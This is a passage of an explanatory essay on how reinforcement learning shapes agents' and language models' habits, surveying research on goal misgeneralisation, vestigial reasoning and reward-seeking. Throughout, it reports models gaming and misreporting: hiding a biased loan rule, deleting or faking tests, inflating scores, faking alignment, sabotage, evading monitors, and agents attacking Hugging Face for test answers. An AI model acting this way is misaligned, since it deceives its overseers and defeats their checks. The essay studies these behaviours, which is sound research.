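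Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured what share of training levels must separate the right goal from the wrong one. They used three games in which a mouse moves through a maze. When they drew levels at random, the agent pursued the wrong goal in two of the games until about 10% of the levels separated the two goals. In the third game, 1% was enough.

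They also prove that a small share of such levels may not be enough. Suppose the return always lies between 0 and 1, and only 1% of levels separate the two goals. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that ends within 0.01 of the best possible average return can therefore produce this agent. The theorem does not show how often this happens.

Their remedy is to train more on levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that its return falls far short of the best possible. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere, so training includes more levels of the second kind. Nobody has to identify the misleading coincidence in advance. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods they tried worked when 1% of levels separated the goals, while random selection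 failed. The best method worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

However, that method had access to the exact best return for each level. When it had to estimate that return from experience, it did worse than random selection in the game with keys and chests. The method also has nothing to select if the training world can't produce any separating levels. And Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct even in rare situations, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something.

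Letting the agent keep learning after deployment is not always safe either. Shah and colleagues continuously trained an agent to chop trees that grow back faster when more are left. As the agent became more skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees. It then received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers allowed regrowth to stop completely, the trees never recovered.

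### What earlier training leaves behind

Retraining an agent on a new task doesn't necessarily remove its old preferences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again on a different object. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for 276 pairs of objects.

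Preferences from the first stage of training persisted, even for colours and shapes that were absent from the second, so the agents weren't simply pursuing the last object they had trained on. These preferences were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. This is hard to explain as a memorised route, although a simple response to colours and shapes could produce it.

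Brown and Young explain this persistence with a small mathematical model. In its simplest form, every colour and shape has a value, an object's value is the sum of the two, and training raises both equally until the sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4 and all values start at 0. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 2 each. If the second stage uses a red diamond, red already contributes 2, so training adds only 1 each to red and diamond. Red ends at 3 and diamond at 1, while cross stays at 2. The agent now values a cross more than a diamond, although it has just trained on diamonds. If the maze contains a blue cross and a blue diamond, the model predicts that the agent will choose the cross nearly three times as often.

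The second stage does not lower the value of the cross, because no crosses appear there. The fuller model lets some features have more influence than others. Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, but it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages.

This goes further than the earlier work, which mostly showed that agents could learn the wrong goal. But Brown and Young tested one type of network and one training method in mazes, with a single run for each sequence of objects. Their model also did only slightly better than one that ignored the order of the stages. Shape usually influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both groups used convolutional networks, a standard type for processing images, and still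 got different results, so designers can't yet rely on a general rule about which features an agent will follow.

If the model is right, the choice of retraining tasks matters for the box-lifting agent. If the designers retrain it only on boxes that it can lift at once, the agent never practises waiting without push-ups. If the network treats a closed lock as a separate situation, the agent may then lift every unlocked box promptly but start exercising again at the next closed lock.

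## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning behave the same way?

A language model goes through much the same training loop as the box-lifting agent, and it can pick up useless habits or exploit a faulty reward in the same ways. But before any training by reward, it has learned to continue text written by people, so it already has many habits, whereas the box-lifting agent starts with random movements. Habits from earlier training therefore seem to explain more of a language model's odd behaviour than of a simulated robot's.

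### Words as actions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its policy assigns a probability to each possible next token based on all the text so far, and each token it picks is an action. Some tokens form tool calls, which make another program run a search or execute code. An episode ends when the model finishes its answer or task. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This passage is called a chain of thought, and the reward is usually not based on it.

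The reward often comes from a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Another model can grade qualities that no program can check, such as a playful style.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If six of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.75, so each correct answer counts as +0.25 and each wrong one as −0.75, apart from a scaling factor. With an outcome reward, every token in an answer gets the same number, including those in a pointless digression, just as all 200 actions of the box-lifting agent shared the credit for one lift.

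GRPO can also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. A robot that starts with random parameters has no habits worth preserving, but a language model trained with this penalty is penalised for dropping any old habit, even a useless one. Its habits may therefore last longer than drift alone would suggest.

### Reasoning that may do no work

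Caleb Biddulph argues in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* that much of a model's chain of thought is left over from training. Early on, training strengthens the reasoning along with the answer whenever the answer is right, whether or not the reasoning led to it. Later, the model may learn to find the answer without writing anything first. The reasoning then no longer affects the reward, but nothing removes it.

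Biddulph's main example is *Do models say what they learn?*, by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They had a 7-billion-parameter language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, act as a loan officer. Each application gave the person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. They told the model to judge whether the applicant would repay, but the hidden rule for the reward was to approve every Canadian and reject every American.

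The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly in a summary of the application. In one pair of applications, a 65-year-old man's expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. The model treated this deficit as a minor concern when he was Canadian, but cited it as a high risk when he was American and added that he might soon retire.

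Biddulph predicted that the trained model would give similar answers without reasoning, and Arditi tested this by forcing the model to start with its recommendation. Accuracy fell to 73.6%, or to 81.3% when the instructions asked only for a recommendation. Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the drop to the situation being unfamiliar to the model.

However, the drop is larger than it looks. About half the applicants are Canadian, so a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The model kept only 48% of its advantage over a coin toss in the first test and 63% in the second.

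A second test counts against Biddulph's conclusion. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application and left the reasoning unchanged. When the model made its recommendations again, about 85% stayed the same, so the answer depended mostly on the written reasoning. In a follow-up, the model could add to the reasoning before it answered, and 75% of the recommendations stayed the same. In at least one case, an added sentence reversed the recommendation.

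The two tests are compatible. Nationality seems to tilt the reasoning towards approval or rejection, and the reasoning then largely determines the answer, although the answer doesn't depend on it entirely. This resembles the Frozen T-Maze, where the agent came to use its location in place of the signal. The talk of deficits and retirement is a pretext, but the text that contains it still affects the answer. The reasoning is probably best described as a habit from earlier training that has become instrumental.

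The experiment also can't show that reasoning survives without any reward, because two parts of the training encouraged the model to keep writing out its reasoning. The model received a reward of up to 0.5 for putting its reasoning and recommendation in the required format, compared with up to 2.0 for a correct recommendation. It also trained with a setting that normally penalises moving away from the original model.

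Training did change the content of the reasoning slightly, depending on what correlated with reward. Arditi and colleagues tried other hidden rules, such as approving everyone whose income exceeded their expenses. After training, the model mentioned the relevant fact more often if mentioning it had tended to accompany correct answers beforehand, and less often if it had tended to accompany wrong ones.

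Biddulph illustrates this with the reverse rule, where only applicants with a deficit should get a loan. A model that discusses income will naturally favour people with a surplus, which is wrong under this rule. It does better when it plays income down or gets distracted by a master's degree, so training strengthens the distraction. If the answer follows the text, avoiding a misleading topic helps the model, although Biddulph says that such reasoning doesn't.

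In another of Biddulph's examples, an OpenAI experiment, a model could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests. When only the outcome counted, the model stated this plan briefly and carried it out. When a monitor penalised any mention of the plan, the model wrote long passages in which it appeared to work on the problem, then deleted the tests anyway.

Biddulph first suspected a hidden code in these passages but now favours a simpler explanation. Early in training, the model would have given up and deleted the tests only after a long failed attempt, so the reward followed long attempts. Without the monitor, the model could later learn to announce the deletion at once, but under the monitor such announcements went unrewarded and the long attempts remained. This would be superstitious behaviour, though Biddulph presents the explanation as speculation.

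A commenter on the essay doubted that vestigial reasoning would survive if training rewarded only outcomes and penalised length, at least on the kind of questions used in training. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably fix it, and *Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports evidence that such a penalty also makes reasoning more faithful. If so, vestigial reasoning, like idle push-ups in a simulator, persists because it does not reduce the reward.

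Some models produce reasoning that people can hardly read. Meta reported that when it trained a code-writing model, gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in training. It can increase later if some successful attempts happen to contain gibberish, because training reinforces the gibberish along with the rest of the attempt. Skinner explained his pigeons' behaviour in a similar way.

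Yet odd text may also be useful. The reasoning model R1 mixed languages, so its developers added a reward for keeping to one, and its performance fell slightly. The mixing may have helped a little, or the extra reward may have interfered with learning the task.

### Better results from random rewards

If training can strengthen habits that don't earn anything, it might change a model even when the reward contains no information at all. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training language models on mathematics with useless or misleading rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* describes three such rewards, following their work:

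- A random reward gives an answer 1 or 0 regardless of what it says, for example with a 50% chance of each.
- An inverted reward gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to correct ones.
- A third reward gives 1 to answers that match an incorrect answer on which most of the model's own attempts agree.

Training with random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Training with correct rewards improved it by 29.1 points.

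Under a random reward, every behaviour has the same expected reward, so, as in the push-up example, the model's behaviour should drift without improving. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement they found to a habit the model already had and a bias in the training method.

The habit is "code reasoning", in which the model writes a computer program as part of its reasoning but doesn't run it. The share of answers with code reasoning rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. This habit can improve the score if it leads to more correct answers, even though the reward never favoured it.

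The increase in code reasoning can hardly explain the whole gain, though. Suppose the share of answers with code rose by 30 percentage points, and answers with and without code each stayed as accurate as before. Answers with code would then have to be about 71 points more accurate than the others to produce a gain of 21.4 points. Shao and colleagues present code reasoning as one example of such a habit, so others may have contributed.

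The bias comes from a part of GRPO that is meant to keep updates small. For each token, the method maximises

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

Here r is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and A is the relative reward of the answer that contains it. The clip function replaces any r outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. If ε is 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

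The formula stops raising a token's probability once r exceeds 1.2 in a well-rewarded answer, where A is positive, and stops lowering it once r falls below 0.8 in a badly rewarded answer, where A is negative. If rewards are random, with good and bad equally likely, the increases and decreases cancel on average while r stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2 the formula can only lower the token's probability, and below 0.8 it can only raise it.

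If a token's old probability was 0.02, clipping can push it back down when its probability rises above 0.024 and back up when it falls below 0.016. But if the old probability was 0.9, the ratio r of new to old probability can never exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Clipping therefore never pushes this token down, but it does push it back up if its probability falls below 0.72. This biases random drift towards what the model was already likely to write.

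This argument concerns single tokens, so it doesn't prove that training will strengthen a whole way of solving problems. But it helps explain why the result depends on the model. Rewards that worked for Qwen models often failed for other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2, which may not have had a habit that was common and useful.

A rival explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results in this field to data contamination, the presence of test material in the text a model learned from. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that spurious rewards activate memorised shortcuts, and it traces the change to particular layers of the network. In its tests, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This is a strong assumption, because better reasoning could also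 cause that change.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that don't appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, so the model is less likely to have memorised the problems. It concludes that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. Testing on new problems could further distinguish memorised answers from a useful habit, since only the habit would help there.

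It is fairly certain that reinforcement learning brought out something the model had learned in earlier training, since a random reward can't teach mathematics. It is much less clear whether the model had learned a method or memorised the answers.

### Goblins in the answers

Useless habits also appear in models that millions of people use. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

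The first clue to the cause was that most of the goblins appeared in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose and whose instructions called for playful language. These made up only 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses did.

The instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI also examined the rewards used in training. It compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour answers with those words. Nobody had intended this, so the goblins began as behaviour that was rewarded by mistake.

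OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. One would expect this if the same parameters control the habit in both situations. Suppose goblins appear in 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of ordinary ones. If training raises the log-odds by 1.4 in both cases, the rates rise to about 4% and 0.04%, roughly four times their original values.

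The habit could then pass from one model to the next, because OpenAI used some answers from training as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given texts. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and investigators also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had removed the faulty reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. For Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model not to mention the creatures.

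The explanation is convincing because it connects the habit to a specific reward and accounts for how the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. But it is a company's account of its own systems, and retraining the same model without the faulty reward would be a stronger test.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists another quirk, "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", among the deceptive behaviours previously found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, but gives no cause for it. The name suggests a purpose, but this evidence isn't enough to assign the behaviour to any of the four explanations.

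### Cheating on tests

Goblins do little damage, but a model that gains reward without doing its task can do a lot. In programming, the reward often depends on automated tests, which are a proxy for what the user wants the program to do. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, states that modern agents often write solutions that only fit the tests, or interfere with the tests themselves. It cites a finding by Thaman that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the chain of thought, whereas the loan officer never stated its rule. OpenAI has also studied models that reason about their graders.

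Researchers at IBM and the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab built four training environments with deliberate loopholes. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes them:

- A model received harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles. It learned to behave safely in what looked like a test and unsafely otherwise, using the style as its cue.
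- A model answered questions and reported whether its answers were correct. When audits were rare, it learned to claim success regardless of the truth.
- A model summarised texts, and the reward measured how many word sequences the summary shared with a reference. It learned to write summaries that scored well but were less useful or coherent.
- A model submitted solutions in a file that also contained a field for the score. It learned to change the score instead of solving the task.

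A simple calculation shows how the audits matter in the second environment. Suppose a claim of success earns 1, a false claim that an audit catches costs 4, and admitting a mistake earns nothing. If the model is wrong and a fraction q of its claims face an audit, a false claim earns on average

(1 − q) − 4q = 1 − 5q

False claims therefore earn a positive reward on average whenever audits check fewer than 20% of claims. At 10%, the average is 0.5 per false claim, and training will strengthen lying whether or not the model has any concept of honesty.

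IBM Research distinguishes these cases from standard reward hacking because a flawed environment can cause them even if the reward is correct. In three of them, however, the model clearly scores well without doing what the designer intended, as the boat did when it circled the lagoon. The first case is closer to the misleading coincidences in CoinRun, because the model relies on a cue that only happened to distinguish tests from ordinary use.

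According to IBM Research, more capable models used the exploits more often, even as they improved at the real task. The exploits also carried over to new tasks, helped models discover other exploits sooner, and passed to "student" models trained on a cheating model's output. The article gives no rates, so the size of these effects is hard to judge.

A correct reward doesn't always prevent cheating either. In a separate experiment, researchers trained a model on programming tasks and removed every response that cheated by treating the tested inputs as special cases. The model trained only on honest solutions, yet it cheated more when later given similar tasks without the filter. The likely reason is that the chain of thought before an honest solution often included reasoning about cheating. Training reinforced this reasoning along with the solution because it came before the reward, even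 though it didn't cause the reward.

*Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and one of the essay's two writers counted this experiment as a success for that view. A reader objected that the experiment shows only that the written reasoning affects later behaviour. Training favours the easiest way for the network to produce the same text, which may differ from the original computation. The written reasoning may be enough to predict whether this model will cheat. The distinction matters more for a model like the loan officer, whose text doesn't mention its rule.

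### Does cheating lead to other misconduct?

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests might learn only a few tricks. It might instead become generally willing to do whatever earns a high score, which is called reward-seeking, or become harmful even in situations that don't involve a score. Experiments support each outcome to some extent.

Researchers at Anthropic reported the broadest spread from cheating to other misconduct. In 2025 they used invented documents to teach a model about possible exploits, then trained it in programming environments taken from the company's real training. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and attempted sabotage, including in the code for the researchers' own paper. Further safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in similar conversations,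 but the misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent.

The UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with openly available models, programming contests and three known exploits. The models consistently learned to cheat, but other misconduct varied between models and training runs. The highest misalignment scores were only about 4% to 12%.

In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained the models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b in a range of exploitable environments, mostly for programming, without telling them about the exploits. Both learned to cheat and did so more often in new environments. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it learned to replace the program that ran its tests with a dummy that always reported success.

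The researchers then ran six tests for other misconduct, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. Scores were around zero before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, which it had already done before learning to cheat.

The researchers also tried to provoke broader misconduct. Partway through training, they added an instruction that called cheating completely unacceptable, expecting the model to learn to defy instructions in general. The reward dropped briefly while the model obeyed, then recovered, but no broader misconduct followed.

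Both models did become broadly misaligned when they learned from examples of harmful behaviour instead of rewards. The invented documents in the Anthropic experiment may explain the difference, since they could have taught the model to connect cheating with a malicious character. Or a model that needs many different exploits may learn separate tricks rather than a single idea of itself as a cheat. The researchers also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak or too narrow.

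It is also unclear how typical the published results are. In the discussion of the 2026 experiment, a reader reported that several private attempts to produce broad misconduct by teaching models to cheat had failed and had not been published. Counting only the published successes would therefore exaggerate how easily cheating spreads to other misconduct.

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, falls between these results. The company trained a model the size of its large Opus models in 80 of its real training environments that it knew were exploitable. In simulated tests, this "Hacker-Opus" carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. But the researchers found no evidence that it sabotaged research, tried to preserve itself or tried to gain reward beyond the current episode.

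A model with a habit of pursuing high scores can therefore do serious harm without a malicious character, if an attack helps it score well. The 2026 experiments provide evidence that cheating can spread to new tasks where the model has something to gain, but little evidence that it usually spreads further. The first exploit fits the third explanation, because the reward mistakenly reinforces it. Cheating on a new task fits the fourth, because the model carries over something it learned in training. The experiments can't yet show whether that is a set of tricks or a general pursuit of reward.

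### The attack on Hugging Face

The same uncertainty applies to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026), OpenAI described its agent as "hyperfocused" on maximising its score. The agent correctly guessed that Hugging Face held the answers to the test and attacked the company to get them.

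An attack like this could also be an attempt to find out how the test's scorer works. An agent trying only to get the answers should stop attacking a system if they are stored elsewhere, while one trying to understand the scorer may attack any system that could help it do so.

Both attacks were aimed at the score. But a test score doesn't normally change a model's parameters, so the agents had no training reward to gain. The most plausible explanation is that they learned to pursue scores during training and kept doing so. This is less certain than the explanation for the goblin habit, which OpenAI could trace to a particular reward.

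Developers may not find a clear cause even in their own models. When Anthropic investigated security incidents involving its models, it couldn't identify a single root cause. Biased reasoning had become less common across its released models, and the company suspects that updated training environments caused the decline. Its pre-release audits had not revealed that the models could misbehave so severely.

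## How well can the reward predict what a trained agent will do?

OpenAI found the reward behind the goblins only after the habit had spread to later models. Developers who want to anticipate such habits can try to predict an agent's behaviour from its reward before they see the trained agent. They should be most confident about how well it will score, less confident about how it will go about its task, and least confident about what it will do in situations where it never received a reward.

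### Score, method and behaviour elsewhere

The score is the safest thing to predict because training changes the parameters in whatever direction raises it. Training can still fail, for instance if the agent never has a lucky success to learn from. The score may also stay near zero for a long time and then jump, which makes it hard to extrapolate. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, 2023) avoids this problem by measuring the least computation with which any model in a family can reach a given score. Measured this way, performance follows a power law in model size and the amount of practice, so it improves smoothly.

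Agents with the same score can behave differently, though. An agent that does push-ups and one that stands still can both lift the box in 80% of episodes, and their reward graphs would look the same. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) argues that understanding trained agents takes more than comparing such graphs. It examines agents that forage in a large simulated world with predators and patches of food that run out. The agents had a memory but no built-in planner, yet they behaved in a structured way that resembled planning.

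Behaviour outside the training environment is even harder to predict, because two agents can get the same score in the same way during training and still act differently elsewhere. The agent that did push-ups while the lock was closed and the one that did them for 160 steps behaved identically in training, but only the first did well in the warehouse without locks.

Predicting an agent's score requires knowing the reward and having a rough idea of what the agent can learn. Predicting its method also requires knowing which high-scoring methods it is likely to find, and predicting its behaviour in other settings requires knowing which cue or motive produces the method. Some behaviour is easier to predict. If a hurdle blocks the whole track, for example, anyone can predict that a successful walker will get over it somehow. Idle push-ups are a typical hard case, because an agent rewarded for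 lifting a box may earn the same reward with or without them.

Researchers disagree about how to make the harder predictions. Some look for the policy with the highest score, some look at what the reward has strengthened during training, and others try to combine the two.

### Look for the highest-scoring policy

Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from advanced AI, argued in 2022 that a sufficiently capable model would learn to "play the training game". It would do whatever scores best, including appearing honest and helpful when that scores well. She reasoned that the people who judge the model sometimes reward something other than what they want by mistake. When they do, a model that aims for high ratings outscores one that does the task honestly, so training favours the model that aims for ratings.

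Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might resemble the brain, makes a related argument about rewards that depend only on outward behaviour. If a reward punishes lies only when somebody detects them, it favours not getting caught over not lying. One example is the false claims of success that raised an agent's reward when audits were rare.

The mistakes can be small. Suppose a camera checks whether the agent has lifted the box. An agent that tries its best earns an average reward of 0.80. Another also tilts the box towards the camera when a lift fails, and a quarter of its failures pass as successes, so it earns 0.85. With the learning rate of 0.1 used earlier, and ignoring random steps, tilting goes from 1% of episodes to 50% in about 22,000 episodes. To rule this out, the reward would have to agree with the task in every case that comes up in training.

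On this view, idle push-ups are easy to predict if they affect the reward. If they raise the success rate from 80% to 82%, a well-trained agent will do them, and if they only lower the reward, it won't. If they make no difference, looking for the highest-scoring policy gives no answer, because policies with and without push-ups tie for the highest score. The prediction is also about the end of training, which may be far off because an entrenched habit can take a very long time to fade.

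Cotra's argument applies to models that understand how their training works. The 49 numbers describing the body of Groth and colleagues' humanoid included no information about a judge, so the humanoid could hardly have learned to tailor its behaviour to one.

### Look at what the reward has strengthened

Alex Turner argued instead in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward changes an agent's parameters but doesn't necessarily become the agent's goal. In one of his examples, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that recognised the rubbish and moved the arm. Even if the robot knows that the button changes its parameters, it has no particular reason to press the button itself, because no thought of doing so has ever come before a reward.

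Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably picks reward when it must choose between getting reward and completing its task. He claims that training by reward doesn't automatically produce such agents, not that they are impossible. He later limited the argument to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

His argument relies on the fact that training can strengthen only what the agent has tried. Suppose the highest-scoring trick has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in each episode. Over 132.3 million episodes, the number in the run Baker and colleagues reported, the chance that the trick occurs even once is about 12%. An observer who predicted that the agent would learn the highest-scoring policy would therefore usually be wrong.

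On Turner's view, we should look to the agent's history to explain idle push-ups. If the agent often did push-ups before successful lifts, it may keep doing them where they earn nothing, because it never did them for the reward. But we can't use this view to predict which of many possible habits will develop unless somebody has watched early training.

Readers of the essay objected that a model with a sophisticated understanding of the world would sometimes think about reward, and that these thoughts would lead to higher scores than thoughts about the task. Training would then strengthen them by the process Turner describes. This objection is much more serious for language models than for the rubbish robot, because language models learn from text that includes a lot of writing about reinforcement learning. A model that has read about graders, the programs or people that score its answers,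 can start reasoning about them without a one-in-a-billion accident.

Turner could reply that anyone who makes this objection accepts his main point. If the objection is right, whether a model aims at reward depends on which thoughts it had during training, so we can't predict this from the reward alone.

### Training as selection among motives

The behavioural selection model tries to account for both the score and the starting point. It treats training as a process that selects among cognitive patterns, meaning any processes inside a model that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence if the actions it produces score well. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay by one of the model's developers, describes three kinds of pattern that could do well:

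- A fitness-seeker aims at reward, or at something close to it, for its own sake.
- A schemer has some other long-term goal and scores well in order to keep its influence after training.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower aims, such as passing particular tests or flattering the user, that together score well in training.

At their best, fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges behave the same way in training, and all exploit a faulty reward. After training, a competent fitness-seeker would look for new ways to get reward when they become available, and a schemer might try to disable oversight. A kludge probably wouldn't pursue strategies unlike those it had practised.

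The essay concedes that the model leaves out important influences, above all the effect of an AI system's own reflection on its motives. Some mixture of patterns can also easily explain almost any behaviour after the fact. The model needs numbers to predict anything, and two groups of researchers have supplied simple quantitative versions.

**A head start that grows.** Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers an agent that chooses among several actions. Action i has an adjustable number zᵢ, which determines its probability pᵢ:

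pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the action earns rᵢ and the agent currently earns r̄ on average, training changes zᵢ on average in proportion to

pᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

The first factor favours common actions, because the agent tries them more often and so training adjusts them more often. The second favours actions that earn more than average.

If push-ups and standing still are the only options and both earn 0.8, the second factor is zero for both, which is why the earlier calculation showed only random drift. Suppose the agent can also flail about, which never leads to a lift, and that before training it flails in 90% of episodes, does push-ups in 6% and stands still in 4%. Push-ups and standing still now both earn more than average, but push-ups gain faster because they start out more common. By the formula, when flailing has fallen to 1% of episodes, push-ups make up about 92% of the rest.

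The push-ups don't help in this example. They win because the agent happened to do them slightly more often while it was learning to stop flailing. Geodesic proves that if training follows the average change exactly, the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good actions keeps growing as long as a worse one remains. With random samples, the less common action sometimes wins, especially if each update is large and uses few samples.

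An agent usually comes to favour the action with the higher average reward eventually, but this can take longer if it rarely tries that action at first. In Geodesic's example, honest attempts at a task succeed 80% of the time and a hack always works. If the hack starts out rare, the agent first learns to make honest attempts and only later switches to the hack. The formula for choosing between two options gives a rough estimate of the delay. With a learning rate of 0.1, a hack that begins at 1% of attempts reaches 50% after about 5,400 episodes, and one that begins at 0.1% takes about 51,000.

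The same formula works for motives if we replace the reward of an action with the average reward of everything a motive leads the agent to do. Two motives that produce the same behaviour in training then get the same reward, so which one prevails depends on which was stronger at the start. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began with different mixtures of motives had identical success rates throughout training but behaved differently in new situations.

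**Many environments.** *Physics of RL*, an essay on how reward-seeking might emerge, asks what happens when a model trains on many tasks at once. Let q be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about how to get reward and acts on it. Let S be its average reward in those attempts and L its average reward in the others. The total is

R = qS + (1 − q)L

The essay calls S the reward-seeking skill and L the local skill. All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, and training adjusts their log-odds. In a single environment, the rates of change are

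- for q: q(1 − q)(S − L)
- for S: a · q · S(1 − S)
- for L: b · (1 − q) · L(1 − L)

Here a and b measure how easily the model can improve each skill. Reward-seeking spreads while S, the reward-seeking skill, is larger than L, the local skill. But each skill also improves with practice, and at first the local skill gets nearly all the practice. If L catches up with S before reward-seeking becomes common, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stays rare.

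Training in more environments can change the outcome if reasoning about reward carries over between tasks better than local skills do. Suppose it carries over completely and local skills don't carry over at all. In every environment, L starts at 0.5, b is 1, and S is fixed at 0.8 to keep the calculation short. If the model begins by seeking reward in 10% of attempts, reward-seeking exceeds half of all attempts after 13 environments. If it begins at 1%, this takes 124 environments, and at 0.1% about 1,200.

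A habit that is ten times rarer therefore needs roughly ten times as many environments. The essay's more detailed simulations showed the same kind of relationship, a nearly straight line on log-log axes. If S stayed fixed, the habit would eventually fade again as the local skills passed 0.8, but it can last if S also improves, as in the full model.

The essay's hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. This contrasts with the usual advice for agents like the CoinRun player, which is to vary training more in order to remove misleading coincidences. Both can be right because variety removes habits that work only in some environments, but reasoning about the grader works in nearly all of them.

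Readers pointed out that the model includes no penalty for reasoning about reward, although longer reasoning takes time and some rewards penalise it. The model also assumes that getting better at the task doesn't help a reward-seeker, but a reward-seeker that knows what the grader will reward still has to produce it. Readers also noted that many skills that carry over well, such as arithmetic, have nothing to do with reward-seeking. The essay itself warns against taking the model's details seriously and proposes measuring the quantities in small language models first.

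Selection models give the most specific answer for idle push-ups. The prediction depends on how often an untrained agent does something like a push-up, how much reward it gains or loses by doing so, and how quickly it could learn an alternative. An untrained network that moves a little more often than it rests may well keep moving.

### Do models follow what they believe the grader rewards?

If training favours models that aim at reward, language models should show signs of this, and the signs should grow stronger as training continues. Several tests have used versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that the company saved while training it to be more capable, before any safety training.

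*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple test in which the model has to output a number. The instructions ask for one kind, but a hint in the prompt suggests that odd numbers earn reward. The version from late in training followed the hint more often than either the early version or the finished o3. It also took the field's label into account. It didn't follow the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss", but increasingly did when it was "score" or "grade". It even worked out a hint written in an obscure and notoriously unreadable programming language.

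The late version sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned and that the developers didn't want it. Threats of an audit reduced the behaviour without eliminating it. When the prompt said that a person would review the reasoning behind every violation, the model sometimes concluded this was a bluff.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report rates for a wider set of tests designed to reveal reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. An early and a late version of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of cases and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In one example from the researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the model answered 4 when the user asked for a random odd number but stray data described a grader that rewarded even ones.

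Such tests have a weakness. A model that reads about a grader in its prompt may suspect a trap and act on what it thinks the testers want to see. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed before the test, in these steps:

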